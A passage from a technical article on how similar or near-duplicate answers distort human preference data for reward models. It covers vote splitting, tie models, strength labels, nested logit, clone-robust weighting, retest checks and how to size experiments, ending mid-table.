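Asking for a single favourite changes the result. The annotators choose $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose the developer turns each choice into pairs in which the chosen answer beats each of the others. These pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ only when an annotator picks one of the two, so $y_1$ wins a share of

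$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.4} \approx 43\%.$$

The missing votes are from the people who picked $y_2$. They all prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, but their labels show only that $y_2$ beat both. Fitting a softmax directly to the choices gives the same 43%.

The developer could also fit the Plackett–Luce model, which applies softmax to a ranking one place at a time. It multiplies the probability of the first choice by the probability of the second choice among the remaining answers. In this example, the best fit makes each warm answer twice as strong as the blunt one, which overstates their lead. First choices lower the warm scores, as before, but everyone who ranks one warm answer first also ranks the other above $y_3$, and the model treats this as additional evidence for warmth.

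| Label | How the developer fits it | Predicted share preferring $y_1$ to $y_3$ | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | 60% | +0.41 |
| Full ranking | Split into pairs | 60% | +0.41 |
| Full ranking | Softmax at each place | 67% | +0.69 |
| Single favourite | Chosen answer beats each of the others | 43% | −0.29 |
| Single favourite | Softmax | 43% | −0.29 |

The last two rows assume complete vote splitting. Real annotators may split their votes less, but a developer seldom knows by how much, so pairs are the safer choice for a standard reward model. Rankings are nearly as safe but easy to overcount. A hundred people who rank all three answers produce 300 pairs, including 200 between a warm answer and the blunt one. Those 200 pairs represent only a hundred independent opinions about warmth, because each person's two votes agree. The developer should therefore put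 all the pairs from one ranking in either the training set or the test set.

For larger sets, asking for only the best and worst answers takes less work than asking for a full ranking. With three answers, this gives the whole order, and with four, it gives the order of five of the six pairs.

### Ties and strength of preference

If the form has no tie button, an annotator who sees no difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ has to guess. Many guesses about the same pair average out to an even split, but most pairs get only one label, so the reward model learns to score one near-copy above the other. Annotators can also guess out of habit. Randomising the answer order cancels out a habit of choosing the first answer, but not a habit of choosing the longer one.

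Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences. Collecting forced choices from more people doesn't solve this, but adding a tie button does, because indifferent people will use it and people with strong preferences won't.

Bakshi and colleagues handle ties with a model that Davidson published in 1970. If $d$ is the score gap (multiplied by $k$, if the model includes decisiveness), then

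$$P(a \text{ wins}) \propto e^{d/2}, \qquad P(b \text{ wins}) \propto e^{-d/2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) \propto \nu,$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily people call a tie. With $d = 0.4$ and $\nu = 1$, the better answer wins 40% of the time, the worse one wins 27%, and 33% are ties. If the form had forced those tied annotators to choose and they had guessed, the better answer would have won 57% of the votes. Bradley–Terry would then give a gap of 0.27 instead of 0.4. The more ties a pair would have produced, the more the guesses shrink its gap.

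A single $\nu$ for the whole dataset isn't enough when some pairs are near-copies. On the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues estimated that $\nu$ was 1.40 times as large for two versions of one model as for unrelated models, and 1.34 times as large for two sizes of one model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a Bradley–Terry model with ties to reward modelling and showed that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preference. It had no human labels with ties, so its experiments can't show how annotators would use the tie button.

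On some forms, annotators also rate how much better the preferred answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways of using these ratings. The first subtracts a margin from the score gap, so the loss keeps pushing the scores apart until they differ by more than the margin. The second gives strong preferences more weight in training. The third treats the label as a probability that the preferred answer is better.

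| Label | Margin | Weight | Probability | Gap implied by the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Developers guessed the probabilities in the table's middle columns, and those guesses matter for near-copies. If one annotator calls a near-copy "negligibly better", the table's probabilities imply a score gap of 0.62. That is larger than the 0.41 gap between warm and blunt answers in a population that prefers warmth by 60 to 40.

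Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the meaning of each label from the data instead. Their model uses thresholds to divide the range of possible score gaps into one interval per label, with the middle interval for answers that are about equal. The probability of a label at or below level $z$ is $\sigma(\zeta_z - s)$, where $s$ is the score gap, $\zeta_z$ is the threshold above level $z$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. On held-out data, the model predicted the label to within one level about 85% of the time. On standard benchmarks, it matched or beat the methods with fixed numbers.

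Strength labels are useful for near-copies mainly because they can separate how many annotators agree from how large they think the difference is. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the same near-copy, but all of them call the difference slight. From the votes alone, Bradley–Terry would give a large gap of 1.39. The threshold model also uses the strength labels, but it still assumes that judgements are equally noisy on every pair, so it can't fully represent a preference that is both slight and consistent. A decisiveness factor would be a natural extension, since the spread of labels within a pair carries information about noise that a plain vote lacks.

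Merging levels such as "slightly better" and "better" throws this information away, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes. Dropping ties also loses information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines its strength labels only for pairs that aren't tied, which would exclude many near-copies. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews other label formats, such as a slider from −1 to 1 or sorting answers into tiers. Its own method tries to infer strength from information that already accompanies the responses, so the labelling form doesn't have to change.

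According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This discards the strength of the preference, so a 51–49 split between near-copies gets the same label as a unanimous vote.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Pairs keep the 60/40 preference intact, but they leave out information about correlations between the options' scores that choices among three contain. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study Thurstone's model with normal noise and a separate correlation for each pair of options. They prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average scores and correlations predict the same result for every pair, so more pairwise labels can't narrow them down.

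The simplest case is one in which all the average scores are equal. Every pair then splits evenly, whether the answers are near-copies or have nothing in common. Choices among three do depend on the correlation. If the noise in $y_1$ and $y_2$ has correlation $\rho$, the noise in $y_3$ is independent, and all three have the same variance, people choose $y_3$ with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

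| Correlation between $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Result of every pair | Share choosing $y_3$ from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50–50 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50–50 | 45% |
| 1 (for $y_1$ and $y_2$, a coin toss) | 50–50 | 50% |

Unequal averages don't solve the problem. With three answers, people's choices depend on two gaps in average score and, once the scale is fixed, two numbers for how much the differences in liking vary. Comparing the answers in pairs gives only three percentages, too few to determine all four quantities. Having people choose among all three answers gives two more.

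The proof that this is enough uses full rankings of three, which a developer can reconstruct from single choices and pairs:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3) = P(y_2 \succ y_3) - P(y_2 \text{ is the favourite of three}).$$

The formula works because anyone who prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$ ranks $y_2$ either first or second, behind $y_1$. In the 60/40 population it gives $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$, which is correct. A developer who wants to learn about correlations therefore needs some sets of three, and pairs drawn from the same answers make those sets more informative.

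Learning every correlation separately would take a very large number of labels. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number needed that grows with the square of the number of options and as $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Near-copies make $\gamma$ small, since hardly anyone ranks a blunt answer between two nearly identical warm ones. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 17 million. The bound covers the worst case, and real estimates should need far less data. But most sampled answers appear in only one candidate set, so a developer would have to predict correlations from measured similarity.

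The tests of the model used simulated choices and people's rankings and ratings of sushi, jokes and films. Given a person's ranking of four options, the model had to predict that person's choice between two others.

| Data | Softmax | Correlated model, trained on pairs | Correlated model, trained on choices from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, perfect correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
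| Simulated, random averages and correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, every person ranking every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films, most-rated | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens films, most-rated | 59% | 55% | 59% |

In all four real datasets, the correlated model did worse than softmax when trained on pairs. Training it on choices from three clearly improved it, but it still did little or no better than softmax. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which softmax already captures. In simulations without any correlations, the correlated model trained on pairs fitted correlations that didn't exist.

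The test also gives credit for predictions that depend on the reader, which a standard reward model never makes because it gives an answer the same score for every reader. Correlations matter more when the aim is to offer a varied choice. The two types of sushi that would together best serve everyone were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna according to softmax, but tuna and sea urchin, which people either love or hate, according to the correlated model.

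### Fitting a nested logit

A developer who already has choices from three or more answers could keep the labels and change the formula. The nested logit sorts the answers into groups of similar options and gives each group a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For answer $i$ in group $g$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{S_g}\cdot\frac{S_g^{\lambda}}{\sum_h S_h^{\lambda}}, \qquad S_g = \sum_{j\in g} e^{r_j/\lambda}.$$

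The first fraction is the probability of choosing $i$ within its group, and the second is the probability of choosing the group. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula becomes softmax. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, extra copies of equal merit no longer raise the probability of choosing the group, and they split its votes.

In the 60/40 example, the group of two warm answers has odds of $2^\lambda e^r$ against the blunt one, where $r$ is the warm answers' lead in score. Matching the observed odds of 1.5 gives

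$$r = \ln 1.5 - \lambda \ln 2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is −0.29, the wrong value that softmax gives. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.06, and with $\lambda$ near 0 it is 0.41, the correct value. But all of these combinations fit the three-way choices equally well. To find $\lambda$, the developer needs sets with different numbers of warm answers, or some pairs with one warm and one blunt answer, because a dataset in which every set has three warm answers and one blunt one contains no information about how votes split.

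When two answers from the same group are shown as a pair, the nested logit reduces to Bradley–Terry with the score gap divided by $\lambda$. It therefore predicts a decisiveness of $k = 1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ controls both how much near-copies split votes and how one-sided the votes between them are. Using one parameter for both is elegant if the two effects come from the same correlated noise, but otherwise it is a drawback.

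Bakshi and colleagues checked this with the language models that judged sets of three. For each of the four judges, they estimated $\lambda$ separately for versions and for sizes of one model. Seven of the eight estimates were below 1, five of them clearly. Typical values of 0.8 to 0.9 correspond to a $k$ of 1.1 to 1.25, close to the estimates from human votes in Arena. But for three of the four judges, $\lambda$ estimated from pairwise choices predicted choices among three less well than $\lambda = 1$ did. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and two sizes of one model, the estimate from sets of three was 1.21, outside the range the theory allows.

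Adding a nested logit to a reward model would take little code. The developer would sort answers into kinds before collecting labels, train $\lambda$ along with the reward model, and minimise $-\ln P(i)$ for the chosen answers. The sorting is harder, because the basic formula puts each answer in one group, but a reply can be warm like one answer and bulleted like another. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that softmax follows from a set of axioms when options are independent, and warns that it fails for redundant ones. Pitis suggests the nested logit as a remedy and describes its use in RLHF as an open direction. No one has yet tested whether it produces better policies.

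### Tying decisiveness to measured similarity

For pairwise data, a less restrictive correction is to let $k$ depend on how alike the answers are:

$$\text{log-odds that } a \text{ beats } b = k_{ab}\,\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr), \qquad \ln k_{ab} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The $x$ values measure similarity, such as in wording or formatting, and training estimates the weights $\beta$. Correlations can't be learned from pairs alone, but here the similarities come from outside the votes, which leaves only a few weights to learn.

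Bakshi and colleagues tested two versions on Arena votes, each with six extra parameters. One used the relationship between the models, and the other used the similarity of their answers. Both adjusted decisiveness and the probability of a tie. The table shows how much each part improved predictions of held-out votes between related models, in thousandths of a nat, the natural unit of log loss. Plain Bradley–Terry's average loss is about 1,050 of these units per vote.

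| Part of the correction | 2024 votes, all outcomes | 2024 votes, winner only | 2025 votes, all outcomes | 2025 votes, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | +6.3 | 0.00 | +7.6 | −0.07 |
| Decisiveness | +0.05 | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.86 |
| Both | +6.6 | +0.33 | +8.3 | +1.05 |

The 2024 columns use relationships between models and the 2025 columns use answer similarity. Nearly all the improvement comes from predicting ties. Decisiveness improves predictions of who wins only slightly, because a somewhat larger gap hardly changes the odds in a close contest. For 2024, the predicted odds between related models were 9% too close to even without decisiveness and 4% too close with it.

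The correction did better than more flexible models with hundreds of parameters, which were fitted to the votes alone to find unusual pairs. The flexible models gained at most 0.2 units per vote overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs of models.

The correction did not clearly improve predictions on new data. In the strictest test, Bakshi and colleagues learned it from the 2024 votes, froze it, and applied it to the 2025 votes. The gain in predicting winners was 0.14 units, with an interval from −2.92 to +1.68. The frozen relationship factors now made the predicted odds too extreme. A frozen correction based on answer similarity was better calibrated and cut the average error in predicted win rates from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points, though its gain in log loss could also be due to chance.

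The ranking of models barely changed either. On the 2024 votes, the largest shift was 8 points on Arena's Elo scale, and no two related models swapped places. Anyone who mainly wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare them directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

A developer training a reward model has even less reason to copy the Arena factors, since it's unclear whether votes between two samples from one policy are more or less decisive than expected. Modelling ties is a better first step. The developer can then add a decisiveness term, with weights estimated from their own labels, but should keep it only if it improves predictions on held-out prompts.

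### Giving near-copies less weight

Near-copies can distort a pairwise dataset even if people don't judge them unusually decisively. Suppose people prefer a warm reply to a blunt one 60% of the time, prefer it to a timetable for the evening equally often, and prefer the blunt reply to the timetable 75% of the time. The warm reply's average win rate is 60% and the blunt one's is 57.5%, so Bradley–Terry ranks the warm reply first. Now add a near-copy of the timetable that gets the same results. The warm reply still averages 60%, but the blunt one now averages 63.3% and ranks first, even though people still prefer the warm reply to the blunt one 60% of the time.

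The Borda count has the same weakness. If the policy writes many timetables, an answer earns a high score by beating timetables.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a remedy in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each answer as a point in a space of embeddings and give it a weight $w$ equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. The fitting procedure minimises

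$$-\sum_{a,b} w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a\succ b)\,\ln\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} + \frac{c}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2,$$

where $p(a \succ b)$ is the observed share preferring $a$ to $b$. The last term, with a small constant $c$, keeps the scores from growing without limit.

In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer changes the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer then gets 0.025 and its copy gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. In the timetable example, giving each timetable half the weight of the other answers would put the warm reply back in first place.

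The three researchers prove that adding a copy changes the weighted scores arbitrarily little if the copy is close enough to the original, and that standard Bradley–Terry training lacks this property. The proof assumes that each annotator's liking changes only gradually across the embedding space, which means that votes between very close answers must be nearly even.

That assumption fails when votes between near-copies are lopsided. In an earlier example, 55% of people preferred a warm answer to either of two blunt near-copies, but 90% preferred one blunt answer to the other. Halving the weight of each blunt answer reduces the more popular blunt answer's lead over the warm one but doesn't remove it. If each answer is counted as tying with itself, the more popular blunt answer has a weighted win rate of 57.5%, compared with 52.5% for the warm answer.

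Weighting also can't repair labels in which votes have already split. If $y_1$ beats $y_3$ in only 43% of the pairs derived from single choices, giving those pairs less weight leaves the 43% unchanged.

For their case study, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang used GPT-4o mini to write answers to the request "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. Standard training gave answers about romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, answers about art had the highest. With weighting, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average rewards for the three topics. Each answer had only one data point, as is common in practice, so the method worked somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof. But the study covers one prompt with simulated annotators, and the researchers say it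 doesn't show how common the problem is.

How good the weights are depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer must now decide when two answers count as close, instead of finding duplicates. An embedding that places "stay up tonight" next to "don't stay up tonight" would give both answers too little weight and blur an important distinction. The weights would be easier to check if the developer grouped answers by kind, as in the earlier audit, and divided each kind's weight among its members.

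### Training methods that pairs do not protect

As the earlier example with ten warm versions and a hundred blunt ones showed, inclusive learning fails even with perfect pairwise labels, because it uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. If the less preferred kind has $M$ versions instead of a hundred, a 60–40 vote gives the preferred kind a total probability of

$$P = \frac{15}{15+M}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that the same decline occurs in other populations of this type. The method reaches the 60% target only when both kinds have the same number of versions.

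Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) asks for something slightly different. Its loss for each pair is

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \delta + \ln\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi(\text{chosen})}\right),$$

which is zero once the policy makes the chosen answer at least $e^{\delta}$ times as likely as the rejected one. With a 60–40 vote and plenty of labels, the average loss is lowest when each version of the preferred kind is exactly $e^\delta$ times as likely as each version of the other. The preferred kind's total probability is then $10e^\delta/(10e^\delta + M)$.

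| Versions of the less preferred kind, $M$ | Inclusive learning | SLiC with $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

A larger $\delta$ only delays the problem, because the number of ways to write a long answer can grow far beyond any fixed multiple. Direct preference optimisation avoids this problem on pairs by dividing each answer's probability by its probability under the starting model. If one kind of answer has a hundred versions, each version is already rare in the starting model, so the number of versions cancels out.

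### Doing without a single score

Some methods don't score each answer individually. A maximal lottery is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, as measured by majority margins. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a mixture by having it compete against other policies, including earlier copies of itself, under a model of pairwise preferences. In the timetable example, the warm reply beats every rival 60% of the time, so a maximal lottery always picks it, however many timetables are in the pool.

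*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues for this approach partly because exact copies can't change its result. Halpern and colleagues add that approximate copies still can, no matter how close they are to the original. An answer that beats every other answer, even by a small majority, also gets all the probability, so the trained policy's answers may be less varied than before, and the next round of candidates may contain more near-copies.

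## Checking a preference dataset for similarity bias

After collecting labels, a developer can test whether similar answers have distorted them. The first two checks below use only the finished dataset, and the others need some new labels. All of the checks work best with a record of who gave each label, when, and where each answer appeared on the screen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that available datasets don't reliably identify annotators and usually don't show what else they had been working on. Developers therefore need to plan these checks before collecting labels.

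### Duplicate answers

A check can start with the share of candidate sets that contain the same answer twice. Labeling a pair of identical answers wastes money but does little harm, because a reward model gives both copies the same score whichever one the annotator picked. In a set of three or more, identical answers can split votes.

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes cleaning a published set of 3,000 reasoning examples. Removing repeated queries and pairs whose chosen and rejected solutions gave the same final answer left 1,659. Filtering by final answer suits maths problems but would be too strict for advice, where two replies can reach the same conclusion in usefully different ways.

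Removing duplicate records is a separate step from checking for similar answers, and it can discard real votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) drops a record if another one has the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. This works well for merging overlapping datasets. But if ten annotators judged one pair and nine of them agreed, the rule would reduce the nine-to-one split to one vote for each side. It would also keep a record whose chosen and rejected answers are identical.

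### Ties and agreement by similarity band

The next step is to sort the pairs into about five bands by the similarity scores saved before the vote, then calculate the share of ties in each band and how often two annotators who both picked a winner agreed.

People can help check the bands because they judge likeness fairly consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate how alike two answers were on a five-point scale. When annotators saw a pair again in reverse order, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. They gave pairs of identical answers the top rating 46 times out of 48.

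If ties rise with similarity while agreement holds steady, annotators probably see the differences between nearly identical answers but often find them unimportant. If agreement falls towards 50%, many annotators are guessing or have opposite tastes. If ties don't rise, annotators may not be using the tie button. In the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43 between how similarly two models worded their answers and how often the models tied.

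Closeness in quality can produce the same patterns, because people usually agree less when answers are close in quality, whether or not the answers are alike. *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares reconstructions of scientific figures, reports that an automated judge matched people's choices more often as the gap between its scores grew. Human judges agreed with each other on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them had judged. Similarity bands are therefore easier to interpret when the pairs in them have similar score gaps.

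Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In one set of aesthetic comparisons, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found individual tie rates from 0% to 25.7%. If the annotators who never call ties labeled most of the near-copies, similarity would seem to reduce ties. Comparing each annotator's tie rates across the similarity bands avoids this error.

### Swapped answer order

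Order influences a choice most when the options are similar. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The order effect can be measured by showing some pairs in both orders, to different people. If $d$ is the log-odds that answer A wins without any order effect, and $\eta$ is the amount that appearing first adds to an answer's log-odds, then A's log-odds are $d + \eta$ when it comes first and $d - \eta$ when it comes second. If A wins 60% of the time in first place and 45% in second, the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20. Half their sum gives $d = 0.10$, so A would win about 53% of the time without the order effect. Half their difference gives $\eta = 0.30$.

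An $\eta$ that raises a 50% win rate to 57% raises an 88% win rate only to 91%, so it is worth estimating $\eta$ separately for the band with the most similar answers.

Human annotators may have no overall tendency to favour the first or second answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that when the order was randomised, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that order affects model judges most when the answers are close in quality. Even if a group of annotators splits evenly, some may favour the first answer and others the second, so the developer should also check each annotator.

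The order of answers in a file may not match their order on the screen. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that in one filtered set of code completions, the preferred completion was always the second. That probably reflects how the log was stored, but anyone who assumed the file kept the screen order would report a very large order effect.

### Two meanings of an even split

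When annotators split evenly between two answers, they may be indifferent, as people often are between near-copies, or half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, as can happen when one gives warm advice and the other blunt advice.

Asking the same people again can separate the two cases. Someone who picks answer A with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

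This is 50% for an indifferent person. For someone who has a firm preference but slips one time in twenty, it is 90.5%.

| Annotators | First vote | Two people agree | One person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% indifferent, 30% firmly for each answer | 50–50 | 50% | 80% |
| Half firmly for each answer | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

The same comparison works for uneven splits. Let $R$ be the rate at which people repeat their own choice, and $B$ the rate at which two different people agree. Averaging the formula over everyone gives

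$$R - B = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the variance measures how much $p$ differs from person to person. With a 70–30 split, two people agree 58% of the time. If people also repeat themselves 58% of the time, they all lean mildly the same way. If they always repeat themselves, 70% firmly prefer one answer and 30% the other. Single votes can't distinguish changing moods from differing tastes, but repeated votes can.

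If people split evenly on a pair because they are indifferent, a tie is the right label. If they split because they have strong opposing preferences, either answer will disappoint half of them, and the developer may want a policy that keeps both kinds of answer or adapts to the user. Discarding every evenly split pair as noise would remove the cases in which people care most.

A reward model's scores are no substitute for repeated labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They also tested reward models, which are now old. One, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 0.86 points apart even when most annotators called the pair a tie.

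A retest should leave several days between the two judgements and hide the first one, because people who remember their choice may repeat it to be consistent. Half of the repeats should keep the original answer order and the other half should swap it. An indifferent person who picks the first answer 70% of the time will repeat their choice 58% of the time in the same order and 42% of the time in the swapped order, which averages to 50%. About 400 repeats in a band will estimate its rate of repeated choices to within five percentage points.

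Low repeat rates can also mean that annotators missed an important difference, such as a wrong dosage, and guessed. Highlighting the text that differs and asking again can test for this. When repeat rates are high, annotators may be divided over the instructions, which the developer can rewrite, rather than over the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

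### What retest studies have found

Even judgements of clearly different answers are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

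With so few repeats, chance could explain the difference between those two rates. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so someone guessing would score below 50%. The researchers picked pairs with large differences, so choices between near-copies would probably be less stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PRISM's participants often saw several answers together, so some of these changes may reflect the other answers shown.

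In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models. Using repeats to interpret the labels on a kind of pair is safer than using them to exclude annotators.

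Written explanations are weak evidence that a choice was firm. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two AI answers and then justify their choice. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. The page showed only one answer, so the experiment tests memory and attention as well as preference, and it doesn't show that the original choices were random.

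Accuracy on held-out labels does not reliably reveal the problem either. Wu trained reward models after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The model learned almost nothing when the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps were reversed, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Reversing every label in a group is a harsher test than having indifferent labelers guess, because guessing reverses only about half of them.

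### A randomised test with a near-copy

None of these checks shows whether near-copies split votes in sets of three or more answers. To test this, a developer can run an experiment like the one with language-model judges, but with human annotators.

1. For each prompt, prepare an original answer, a near-copy of it, an outsider of a different kind and an unrelated answer that resembles neither. If the dataset came from one policy, the original and its near-copy should be two ordinary samples from that policy.

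2. Use a separate round of votes to choose a near-copy and an unrelated answer of about equal quality.

3. Show every annotator the original and the outsider. Randomly decide whether the third answer is the near-copy or the unrelated one, and randomise the order.

4. Ask for a single favourite, then compare the odds of the outsider against the original in the two groups.

Replacing an answer is better than adding one, because both groups then have the same amount to read and the same number of positions on the screen. Suppose the results are as follows:

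| Third answer | Outsider | Original | Third answer's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Unrelated | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The shift in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.30}{0.45} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Luce's axiom predicts no shift, but this shift is as large as complete vote splitting between two copies would produce. A negative shift would suggest that the near-copy made the original look better. The unrelated answer must resemble neither the original nor the outsider, because if it resembled the outsider, it would take votes from the outsider and exaggerate the shift.

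The standard error depends on the four vote counts. With 500 sets in each group, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{225}} \approx 0.15,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. That is enough to detect severe splitting but not a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{0.40}+\frac{1}{0.30}+\frac{1}{0.30}+\frac{1}{0.45}\right) \approx \frac{89}{\delta^2}$$

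sets, assuming similar vote shares.

| Shift to detect | Where a shift of this size has appeared | Sets per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Complete splitting | 190 |
| 0.40 | People rating Claude 2.0 and 2.1 | 560 |
| 0.10 | Model judges, pooled over prompts | 9,000 |
| 0.03 | Model judges, within prompts | 99,000 |

At $1.40 a judgement, the price used earlier, the test costs about $1,600 to detect a shift of 0.40 and $25,000 to detect a shift of 0.10. The cheaper version is usually enough. A developer worried about close contests that a shift of 0.10 could reverse can collect pairs instead.

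These numbers assume that the sets are independent. If ten people judge each set and their choices have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times as many labels. Using a new prompt for each set avoids this. If prompts repeat, the developer should compare the two groups within each prompt and then combine the results, to avoid the pooling problem in the judge experiment.

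### How much data a general test needs

The near-copy test checks for one violation of Luce's axiom, and testing for every possible violation is much harder. Luce considered comparing the odds of choosing one option over another when the two are offered alone and when a third is added, and he roughly estimated that this would take thousands of choices. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves how the minimum number of choices needed to test for every violation grows with the number of options.

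Let $n$ be the number of options and $\delta$ the distance between people's actual choice probabilities and the nearest ones that obey the axiom. (This $\delta$ is not a log-odds shift.) A test that covers every possible set of options and works for any violation of that size needs at least some constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\ln n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

choices. For large $n$, the requirement roughly doubles with every two options added. If the test covers only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to $n/\delta^2$, which is far more manageable. These are lower limits, so a real test may need more.

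Seshadri and Ugander also explain why a test can't detect any violation in some datasets. The test needs loops, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, or the same two answers shown both as a pair and within a larger set. Without loops, some set of scores will fit whatever people choose. Many preference datasets have one pair per prompt and never show either answer again, so they contain no loops. A good Bradley–Terry fit to such a dataset therefore doesn't show that similarity has no effect. A developer can add loops cheaply by choosing a few hundred prompts and having annotators compare every pair among three answers to each prompt.

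### Comparing a new policy with the old one

A new policy and the one it replaces often write similar answers, so a developer should compare them directly instead of relying on each one's results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues measured the advantage of direct comparison in the simulation mentioned earlier, which covered 66 pairs of related models and used the scores and values of $k$ they had estimated from Arena. The table shows the typical error in the new model's estimated win rate, in percentage points.

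| Votes with a winner | Against other models, plain Bradley–Terry | Against other models, corrected for $k$ | Directly against the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
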